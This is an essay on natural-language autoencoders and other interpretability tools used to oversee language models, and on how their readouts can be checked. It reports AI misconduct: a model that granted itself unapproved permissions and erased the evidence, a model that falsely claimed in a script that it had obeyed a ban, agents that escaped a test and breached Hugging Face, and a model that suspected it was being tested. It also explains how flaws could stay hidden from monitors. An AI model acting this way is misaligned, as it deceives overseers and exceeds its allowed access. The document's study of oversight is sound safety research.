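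The verbalizer can also miss a fact stored several tokens back, which can affect the answer through later layers without ever being in the activation the verbalizer receives. Denamganaï proposes translators that take many activations and the conversation as input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that information that can't be expressed in text doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits so far. But an audit that relied only on readouts would be unlikely to notice that such information was missing, because the text would show no gap.

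## Checking a readout against other evidence

An overseer can't tell from a readout's wording whether a claim is false or something has been left out, so they have to compare the readout with other evidence. Agreement between the two is reassuring only if they would usually be wrong in different cases.

### How often two checks miss the same claim

Suppose an overseer puts every readout through two checks, each of which lets 10 percent of false claims through. If their misses are unrelated, both let the same false claim through only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they tend to miss the same claims, the figure is higher. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. For two checks with the same miss rate m, it becomes

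P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 percent. With ρ = 1 it is 10 percent, and the second check adds nothing.

This matters most when false claims are common. About three quarters of the specific details in readouts for Opus 4.6 were false. Suppose each check accepts 10 percent of false claims and rejects 10 percent of true ones. A detail that passes one check would then still be false 25 percent of the time. Passing a second, independent check would lower that to about 4 percent, but if the errors of the two checks correlate at 0.5, only to about 16 percent.

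Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 open models judge true and false statements, using written answers and linear probes on the models' activations. Two models' written answers both accepted a false statement 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.1 percent for two probes. The probes made fewer joint errors only because each was more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the answers). Pairing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but joint errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind, joint errors rose slightly.

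More capable judges may share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation among the frontier models on that dataset. Errors of a frontier model and a small open model correlated at only 0.07, so a weaker judge can be the more useful second opinion. But accuracy matters as well as independence. On the same questions, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right slightly more often than a vote of 11 mixed models.

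*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and a target model and its verbalizer share both. These studies tested models on statements and answers, so they don't measure how strongly a translator's errors correlate with those of a probe on the same activation. But they are a good reason not to assume that the correlation is zero.

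Disagreement between checks can expose an error that only one of them makes but not, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, an error they all share. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial remedy that needs no labels. They give two readers a statement and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both readers accept both statements, they must share an error. An overseer could use the same method with two activation oracles, asking each separately whether the target model suspects it is being tested and whether it doesn't. However, the method misses the error if both oracles accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

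### What a check can share with the translator

Two readers of the same *activation* will both miss a suspicion that is represented only at another token or layer. They may also share a *base model*. An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, and an activation oracle usually does too, so all three may have learned that engineers with convenient secrets appear in safety tests. Two NLAs that were first trained on the same *summaries* may both tend to describe what a model "expects". If the same *judge* grades both texts, it may make the same mistake on each, such as reading a description of an exam question as a suspicion of being tested.

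The overseer's own hypothesis can also easily influence both how they interpret a readout and how they check it. Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem even though its written calculations came to 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers before they used an NLA to investigate. Someone who expects mislabelled data is more likely to see it in an ambiguous readout, and will also choose the next check with that in mind.

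The table gives a rough ranking, starting with the checks that share most with an NLA.

| Check | What it shares with the NLA | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition across tokens | Everything except the exact activation | The claim isn't a one-off product of random word choice |
| A second translator | Usually the base model and activation, sometimes the summaries and judge | The claim doesn't depend on one verbalizer's training |
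| A probe or SAE | The activation, and sometimes labels from a language model | The activation contains the information |
| Single neurons | The activation, and often a model's descriptions of the neurons | The target's own components carry the information |
| A causal edit | The reconstructor, if it produces the edit | The information affects behaviour |
| Training-data search | The hypothesis | The behaviour has a plausible source |
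| Behavioural prediction | The hypothesis, and sometimes the judge | The claim forecasts what the model does |
| A planted secret | Little, because researchers know the answer beforehand | The translator can report facts of this kind |

The last row is a test of the translator. It can't confirm any particular readout, but it is the main way to learn how often a translator is right about something that the transcript doesn't contain.

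The value of repetition depends heavily on the correlation between readouts. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent opinions n correlated ones are worth with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the errors in neighbouring readouts correlated at 0.5, ten readouts would be worth 1.8 independent ones, and 50 would be worth slightly less than two.

A second translator is a better check if it has a different origin from the first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their NLA verbalizers into activation oracles by training them to answer questions, and such an oracle would be a poor check on the NLA it came from. The J-lens has less in common with an NLA because it has no verbalizer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which clusters the activations at each layer and learns to disregard the clusters that give poor word lists.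 It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still a single matrix at each layer, so it can't add a made-up narrative to the words it lists.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA readouts mentioned Russian long before the reply began. They suggested that the model had inferred from small cues in the prompt that the user's first language was Russian.

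The prompt mentioned vodka, so the verbalizer could have guessed Russian from that word. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the readouts mentioned Russian before that word appeared in the prompt. They also replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. This second result, which doesn't involve the NLA, shows that the reply didn't depend on the word "vodka". That fits the readouts, but it doesn't show that the model had inferred anything about the user.

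The researchers then counted the languages named in the readouts for five transcripts, which ended in replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the readouts repeatedly named the language of the coming reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Repetition alone would have been weak evidence, because a verbalizer biased toward Russian would also name it repeatedly. But such a verbalizer would have named Russian in the Korean transcript too, so the comparison rules out that explanation.

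The early and persistent mentions led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English and left the responses untranslated. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They searched the data and found matching examples.

This is the strongest of the checks on Opus 4.6, because the file of mismatched prompts and responses exists independently of the activation, the verbalizer and any judge. The readouts did prompt the search, and a determined searcher can find some support for many ideas in a very large dataset, but this prediction was unusually specific. To show that the faulty data caused the replies, the researchers would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the replies stopped. Even that wouldn't confirm the wording of any one readout, because the model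 may have learned a link between certain phrasings and Russian without representing anything like "this user is not a native speaker".

### A tool result that the model ignored

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

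According to the readouts, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later returned to that number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the 91 feature had the stronger influence.

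The graph and the NLA both describe the same model, but the graph is built with an SAE instead of a verbalizer, and there is no reason to expect an SAE to share a verbalizer's tendency to produce plausible stories. The graph also estimates influence on the answer, which a probe doesn't do. So the claim that the model calculated 491 in advance has fairly good support.

It is less clear whether the model was being deceptive. References to deception and an awareness of something incorrect appeared in the readouts only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but it relies on the absence of such references at earlier tokens, and readouts often omit things. The graph can't settle this, because two features for the endings of numbers give no information about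 intentions.

SAE features tend to support the general sense of a readout more than its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong overall agreement between their NLAs' readouts and SAE features, but the readouts were often more specific than any feature. For example, a feature for Korean history would support a readout about Korean history even if the readout also named a book that the text never mentioned. Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features together in its assessment of Opus 4.6, which makes sense because each covers little.

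### Single neurons as a check

An SAE is itself a trained model, and its list of features depends on its training data. The target's own neurons can be examined without training another model. A neuron here is one unit inside a layer that takes a value at each token, multiplies a fixed vector by that value, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Researchers long avoided interpreting models through individual neurons because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

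In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An overseer with no labelled examples of suspicion could therefore look for neurons that seem to represent it and check whether those neurons are active where the readout mentions suspicion.

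Choosing the neurons brings a language model back into the process. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to choose them, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and J-lens word lists. The automated descriptions can miss what a neuron does. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its description doesn't mention John.

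Large models also have many more neurons to check. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active at each token to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Looking up a few chosen neurons would still be easy, but concluding that no neuron represents a suspicion would take far more work.

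### Editing a readout and watching the model

Of these tools, only the attribution graph tests whether the information affects what the model does. To test that, researchers have to change the information and observe the result. An NLA makes this convenient because they can edit the readout and have the reconstructor turn the edited text back into a vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the carrot couplet. They took the readout for the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". If z is the original text and z′ the edited one, the direction of the edit is

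Δ = ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z),

and the new activation is

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50 percent. Some of the other outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

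In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, but Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer at which earlier research had located the planning. The test may have failed in Opus because the plan lies at another layer or extends over several tokens, or because the reconstruction isn't good enough.

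The successful edits don't show that the original readout was true, because Δ in the formula depends only on the two texts. The activation h affects only the size of the change. If the verbalizer had made up the rabbit, the same edit would have produced the same direction, and adding a "mouse" direction could still have made the model write about a mouse.

The experiment does test whether the reconstructor uses words the way the target does. The NLA described earlier, which swaps "staged" and "real" in everything the overseer sees, loses nothing in its reconstruction score, but an edit could expose it. If the overseer changed "real" to "staged", the reconstructor would produce a vector for "real", and the target would start behaving as though the situation were real. An edit through the reconstructor is therefore a partly independent check. The NLA still turns the text into a vector, but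 the target's reaction is independent of the NLA because NLA training never changes the target.

An overseer could make the edit more independent by obtaining the vector elsewhere, for example from pairs of ordinary prompts that differ in the relevant respect. Removing the original direction should then matter as much as adding a new one. If subtracting a "rabbit" vector obtained this way made the rhyme disappear, while subtracting equally long vectors for other animals did not, that would be better evidence that the activation had represented a rabbit.

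The second edit avoided the most obvious problem with the mouse edit. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The readouts mentioned the reward and a suspected alignment test, and described both odd and even answers as still under consideration.

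Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed mentions of reward in the readouts to mentions of penalty. They averaged the resulting direction over five readouts for the symbol that closes the line of code, and added it at that one token. They repeated the procedure ten times, with new readouts each time. The edit made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and had a larger effect than a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the edit hadn't just broken the model. The word "penalty" also doesn't name an odd number the way "mouse" names a mouse, so it is harder to explain the result as a push towards a particular word.

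The edit could also have worked by weakening the representation of the reward, without making the model believe in a penalty, because Opus gives odd numbers anyway when nobody offers it a reward for even ones. To test this, researchers could change the prompt so that the user asks for any number at all. If the model believed in a penalty, it should give fewer even numbers than it does with no system prompt, whereas if the edit had only removed the reward, it should give about as many. The original behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

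A failed edit is also hard to interpret. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 small models by steering along a probe direction. The direction was built from questions that Anthropic had used to detect models of this type, and steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the secret trigger worked better, but an overseer wouldn't know the trigger. A direction that helps detect a behaviour may therefore not control it, so an overseer shouldn't reject a readout just because steering had no effect.

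### Measuring suspicion of a test

An overseer can't see whether Opus 4.6 believes it is in a test, but can do things that should make that belief more or less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried three such changes and checked whether the readouts changed too. As before, a transcript counted as aware if the grader marked the readout from at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens.

Anthropic first compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with real use. On 10 of the 16, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as showing that the model was aware of being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text. Anthropic reports 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure was under 1 percent for ordinary conversations from users who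 had agreed to share their data.

The 5 percent line comes from the internal Claude Code transcripts, where the procedure flagged two out of 50. With a count that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so results just above the line don't mean much. The result for SWE-bench Verified is harder to dismiss, and some of its readouts named the benchmark.

The researchers then steered the model with the "this is a test" vector from the Opus 4.6 audit, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of a middle-layer activation. On all six evaluations, steering towards the vector increased the awareness of being tested in the readouts, and steering away reduced it. They also looked at earlier transcripts from nine alignment evaluations in which they had only steered away from the vector. Six showed almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, awareness fell steadily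 in both the readouts and the visible text as the steering grew stronger.

Steering is the least independent of the three changes, because it alters the activations that the verbalizer reads. If researchers add a vector for "test" and the readouts then mention tests, the verbalizer can evidently read that vector, but its readouts of the unsteered model may still be inaccurate. The matching fall in the visible text on three evaluations is more useful, because the verbalizer did not write that text.

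Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from a user who says they have just made a compound in the lab and asks for help identifying it. Awareness in the readouts was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

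All three results fit the view that the readouts track a suspicion in the target. Two of them, the comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts, also fit text inversion. If a verbalizer recovered the gist of a formal chemistry question and inferred on its own that the question looked like an exam, it would mention tests less often once the prompt read like a message from a chemist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer is less able to draw such inferences because it receives only one activation. This is reasonable but speculative, and one activation can be enough to recognise the format of a well-known benchmark. Claude wrote the new prompts, and a Claude grader judged their realism. If Claude models associate the same features with tests, the rewriting removed exactly the features that a verbalizer made from Claude would detect.

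A text-only control could test this by having a model read only the transcripts and rate how much each one looks like a test. If its ratings rose and fell with the readouts, these two changes would give no reason to prefer the readouts to the text.

The blackmail test is the exception. It was the only evaluation where more than 5 percent of transcripts openly mentioned a suspicion of being tested, and the readouts showed that suspicion less often than the transcripts did. The open mentions make this test a useful check because they are close to a right answer. Sampling may explain part of the gap. If a suspicion takes up 1 percent of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it 60 percent of the time. But the readouts also missed the suspicion right beside the open mentions, so a readout that shows no suspicion is weak evidence that the model has none.

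For these reasons, the figures show the direction of a change but don't measure how strongly the model believes something. A figure of 26 percent doesn't mean that the model saw a 26 percent chance that it was in a test, or that it believed it was in a test in 26 percent of cases. The figure also depends on how many tokens the researchers read per transcript. If 1 percent of readouts mention a test, reading 50 tokens per transcript flags about 40 percent of transcripts. Reading 10 would flag about 10 percent, and reading 200 would flag about 87 percent, even though the model is the same.

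Changing the number of tokens would not change which of two conditions ranks higher if suspicion were spread evenly through the responses. But when suspicion occurs in one short passage, it is easier to miss in a longer response. Comparing two versions of the same evaluation is therefore safer than comparing a short quiz with a long agent task, unless the two versions produce responses of different lengths.

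An overseer could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs partly because a model that rereads the whole conversation may connect clues that it hadn't connected while answering. That is a good reason to keep using the readouts, but a weaker reason not to ask the model as well, since its answer doesn't depend on the verbalizer or the sampled tokens.

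### Probes for reward hacking

NLAs take too much compute to run on every token, so a check that needs almost none is valuable. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described one in *Models know when they're reward hacking*. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure that a model is scored on without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire tested three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

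The probe rests on a difference in means. The researchers wrote simple code examples with and without cheating, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average of h(cheating) − average of h(not cheating).

The probe's weights are the numbers in v. Scoring an activation of about 8,000 numbers takes about 16,000 operations, while a 500-token readout from a 70-billion-parameter verbalizer takes about 70 trillion, at two operations per parameter per token. Goodfire reports that its probes detected cases of reward hacking that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data.

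Such a probe could have helped with a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The readouts described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the visible text contained no such reasoning. The script itself proves that the claim was false. A high probe score at the same tokens would add some evidence that the model represented this as cheating, since the probe doesn't use the NLA's verbalizer or Claude's summaries.

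A high score would not show that the model meant to fool a grader in particular. To find out what their direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image program that hid information it would need later. The direction evidently responds to discussions of cheating as well as to cheating. A high score might therefore come from a conversation about how to prevent reward hacking, much as the NLA procedure flagged two conversations about designing evaluations. Goodfire also counts recognising an evaluation as a form of reward hacking, so a high score might mean that the model suspected it was being tested but had no intention to deceive.

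An overseer might use the probe to choose which tokens the NLA reads. This saves a lot of computation, but the two tools are then no longer independent checks. If the probe misses 10 percent of cases, the NLA never reads them, and the combined system misses at least 10 percent however good the NLA is. Running the NLA on a small random sample of the tokens that the probe did not flag would give some idea of what the probe misses.

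### When checks disagree

Sometimes two tools seem to disagree because they measure different things. A probe can detect that a hint changed an answer while the readout at that token only describes the question, and both can be right. A readout may also be correct about an activation even if steering there has no effect, because the model may not use that information or may hold a second copy of it elsewhere. The overseer should therefore first check that both tools are testing the same claim at the same tokens.

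When a readout and another method disagree, their error rates determine how much each should count. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model suspects a test. The readouts mention a suspicion, which they do in 60 percent of transcripts where there is one and 10 percent where there isn't. This multiplies the odds by six and raises the chance to 40 percent. A probe then detects no suspicion. It misses 30 percent of real suspicions and detects none in 90 percent of the other transcripts, so this result divides the odds by three and lowers the chance to about 18 percent. The overseer should still think a suspicion somewhat more likely than at the start. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and all the rates are invented. Real rates have to come from models with planted secrets, and planted suspicions may be easier to find than those a model forms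 by itself.

Judging by the blackmail test, NLAs often miss a model's suspicions, so a readout that mentions none should count as little evidence that the model had none. A specific claim that nothing else supports should also count for little, because NLAs often invent details. If a readout contradicts the transcript about the input, the transcript is right. The overseer should then have less confidence in the rest of the readout, but the error doesn't refute it, since a readout can misquote the input and still identify its topic correctly.

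When the checks still conflict, a new experiment is usually more useful than another reading of the same activation. In the Kyle case, the overseer wants to know whether Claude would leave the engineer alone if the threat were real. Researchers could test this by writing increasingly realistic versions of the scenario. If blackmail becomes more common as the readouts mention tests less, the original good result was probably misleading. If Claude never blackmails Kyle, even in versions that neither the readouts nor its own answers describe as a test, the overseer can trust the result more without deciding whether the sentence about a "constructed scenario" was true.

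## What follows when oversight rests on one translator

Checking a readout against independent evidence takes time and compute, so an organisation in a hurry may come to rely on whichever tool is easiest to use. A translator is easy to use because its output is already in English.

### Where developers use readouts today

Anthropic is the most visible user of NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing write that NLAs are commonly used in pre-release audits and give two examples. NLAs helped researchers find that Claude Opus 4.8, while still in training, sometimes seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself permissions nobody had granted it, then removed the evidence. The readouts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

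These examples depend on the translator to different degrees. In the Mythos case, people could establish without a translator what the model had done, and the readouts added a motive. In the Opus case, the readouts were the main reason to think anything was happening, so a false readout would do more damage.

Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to investigate incidents. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and cites Anthropic's recent cybersecurity incidents and the attack during AISI's evaluation. According to the same December 2026 update, tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

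Even so, a particular result can depend heavily on readouts. In Anthropic's procedure for measuring evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, a transcript can get a high score only if the readouts connect the model's suspicion to a choice it made. If the translator misses the suspicion, the transcript can't get a high score, regardless of the other evidence.

Anthropic allows for more doubt in its overall risk ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised a rating in its August 2026 Risk Report, although it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic raised the rating because it was uncertain, not because readouts or any other tool had produced a new finding.

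OpenAI's best-known incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at the company and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations or interpretability in OpenAI's 51-page report or in a 91-page report by outside investigators. According to OpenAI's report, the company's current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time.

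Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only when those fail. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers don't yet understand well.

### The same miss at three stages

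Taylor divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Ideally, each stage catches some of what the others miss. If each stage independently missed 20 percent of problems, only 0.8 percent (0.2³) would get past all three. But if every stage relies on the same translator, and it always misses the same 20 percent, all of those problems will get through.

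The choice of layer can cause such a miss. In the auditing game, NLAs trained on a later layer never revealed the model's motive. A developer who used only that layer would have missed the motive in the audit, in the monitor's logs, and when investigating why the model kept adding chocolate to recipes.

Some questions may be hard to answer from readouts of any layer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then had to decide from a readout whether the square had misled the model. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps and then levelled off, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped much.

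Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and others in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than using the transcript alone to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Overseers often need to know how a model would behave under different conditions. An auditor wants to know whether it would behave as well outside a test, and an investigator may want to know whether it would have attacked without a certain instruction. Rerunning the model with a different prompt can help answer these questions, whereas more readouts may not.

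The people and models around the translator can miss the same things it does. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August Risk Report, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of a conflict of interest. Even with that acknowledgement, the verbalizer, the grader and the reviewer may all treat a pattern as innocent if Claude models tend to do so.

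A problem that every internal check misses can last until something outside the company draws attention to it. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress says that the company's earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records of past evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI reported a similar failure. A company that relied on one translator would face the same risk, though no translator was to blame for this delay.

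### Readers who believe fluent text

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description correctly explains what the activation does. They compare readouts to a model's written reasoning, which readers may also mistake for a report of the process behind an answer, and to people's introspective reports, which can differ from the processes that govern their behaviour. They conclude that unverified readouts bring back the problem that NLAs were supposed to solve.

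This argument is about what readers should believe, but experiments with language models as readers give evidence of what they actually believe. In the fine-tuning test described earlier, for example, an agent mistook the readouts' stock phrases for the main finding.

But trusting readouts can also improve accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given readouts of four to eight activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so readouts had less to add. A strong reader may therefore gain little from readouts and still be misled by false ones.

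Reducing false claims doesn't necessarily solve this. Bazzani and Mossing trained three NLAs for 50 extra steps with a judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Claims that could be checked against the text became substantially more accurate, but the NLAs became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected by steering. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the readouts became vague and full of hedges.

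The judge could score only claims about the text. If claims about beliefs don't improve as much, the readouts will contain fewer obvious mistakes to warn readers, but the mistakes that matter most will remain. The experiment didn't measure whether this happens.

People may trust readouts too much because a false sentence about a model's suspicion reads exactly like a true one, and few overseers have time to test each sentence. The experiments don't show how large this effect is in people, because the readers were language models and people may react differently.

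### A translator that falls behind its target

Developers keep training their models, and a translator built for one version may misread the next. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves activations with

shift = average of ‖h(fine-tuned) − h(original)‖² / σ²,

where both activations come from the same token of the same prompt, and σ² is the typical squared distance of the original model's activations from their average on ordinary prompts. A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing. A shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as ordinary activations vary.

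They applied this to 20 Taboo models made from each of four open models, and read them with the original models' NLAs.

| Original model | Shift, ordinary prompts | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, ordinary prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
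| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

(Shifts are medians and changes in FVE are averages over the 20 models.)

For Llama, the loss was about four times as large on prompts about the secret word as on ordinary ones. A developer who tested the old NLA only on ordinary prompts would see a modest loss and might keep using it, missing the much larger loss on the subject that training had changed. If training had changed the model by accident, the developer wouldn't know which subject to test.

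The shift could serve as a warning that the translator needs testing, and measuring it only requires running both versions of the model on the same prompts. But no single threshold would suit every model. Gemma 3 27B's activations shifted a lot with little loss of FVE, while Llama's NLA lost at least 2.8 times as much FVE per unit of shift as the others. A stable FVE also doesn't prove that the readouts are accurate, because reconstruction can succeed with false text.

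Anthropic's own NLAs are probably somewhat out of date for the models they read, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build them from versions of Claude taken before or early in reinforcement learning. They report that NLAs transfer well between versions but say they didn't study this carefully.

Making the translator easier to update would help. Denamganaï describes work by Zhao and others on a shared decoder that needs only a small adapter for each new model. But if developers used the same decoder for many models, a blind spot in it could affect all of them.

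### What outsiders can check

An outside reviewer without access to the model can't tell whether a published readout is accurate, because they can't generate a second readout, try another layer or edit the activation to see what changes.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how limited investigators' access can be. Henry says that staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Without querying the model, nobody could have checked a readout, even if OpenAI had provided one.

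With access to a company's documents, a reviewer can look for gaps in its reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, lists evidence that includes five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. To find out whether a suspicion described in a translator's text was actually present in the model, the reviewer would need to run experiments.

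Legislators are even less able to check a readout. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts. Its follow-up letter quotes the company's account that Mythos 5 recognised its action would be an attack if the environment were real, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If Anthropic offered a readout as evidence of whether the model really believed this, the office would have to take the company's word that the readout was accurate.

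Outsiders can test the methods on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several NLAs, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code and fitted matrices for their J++ lens. Researchers can use these releases to find general weaknesses, but not to measure the error rate of a private translator on a private model.

As a partial substitute, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the closed model's inputs and reading the open model's activations. This could flag text that looks like a test or an attack. But much like the text-only control described earlier, it shows how another model interprets the transcript, so it can't reveal a secret that only the closed model learned in training.

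### When clean readouts become the goal

A developer who sees a worrying readout during training will want to act on it, but some responses make later readouts less informative. For example, a developer might have 1,000 candidate models, 200 of which have a hidden flaw. The translator reveals the flaw in 140 of them, always misses it in the other 60, and never raises a false alarm. Discarding the 140 leaves 60 flawed models among the remaining 860, which lowers the share of flawed models from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

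That is a real improvement, but the translator can't help any further. Every remaining model has clean readouts, so each will get a clean result in the final audit whether or not it is flawed. If the translator's misses were partly random, a second reading would catch some of the 60, but the systematic misses would remain.

Training on the readouts could leave more flawed models than discarding the 140 whose readouts mention the flaw. If the developer penalises such readouts, a model may lose the flaw, or it may keep it in a form that the translator no longer describes. If the penalty removed the flaw from 90 of the 140 models and only hid it in the other 50, the developer would have 110 flawed models with readouts that don't mention the flaw, compared with 60 if the developer had discarded the 140.

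Henry cites research in which models defeated a tool that reads activations. Shone and Dunlap tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models scored worse on tests of it. When Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, the score rose but the claims didn't improve. Neither Shone and Dunlap nor Dingeto trained a target model on its own readouts, so their results support the argument only by analogy.

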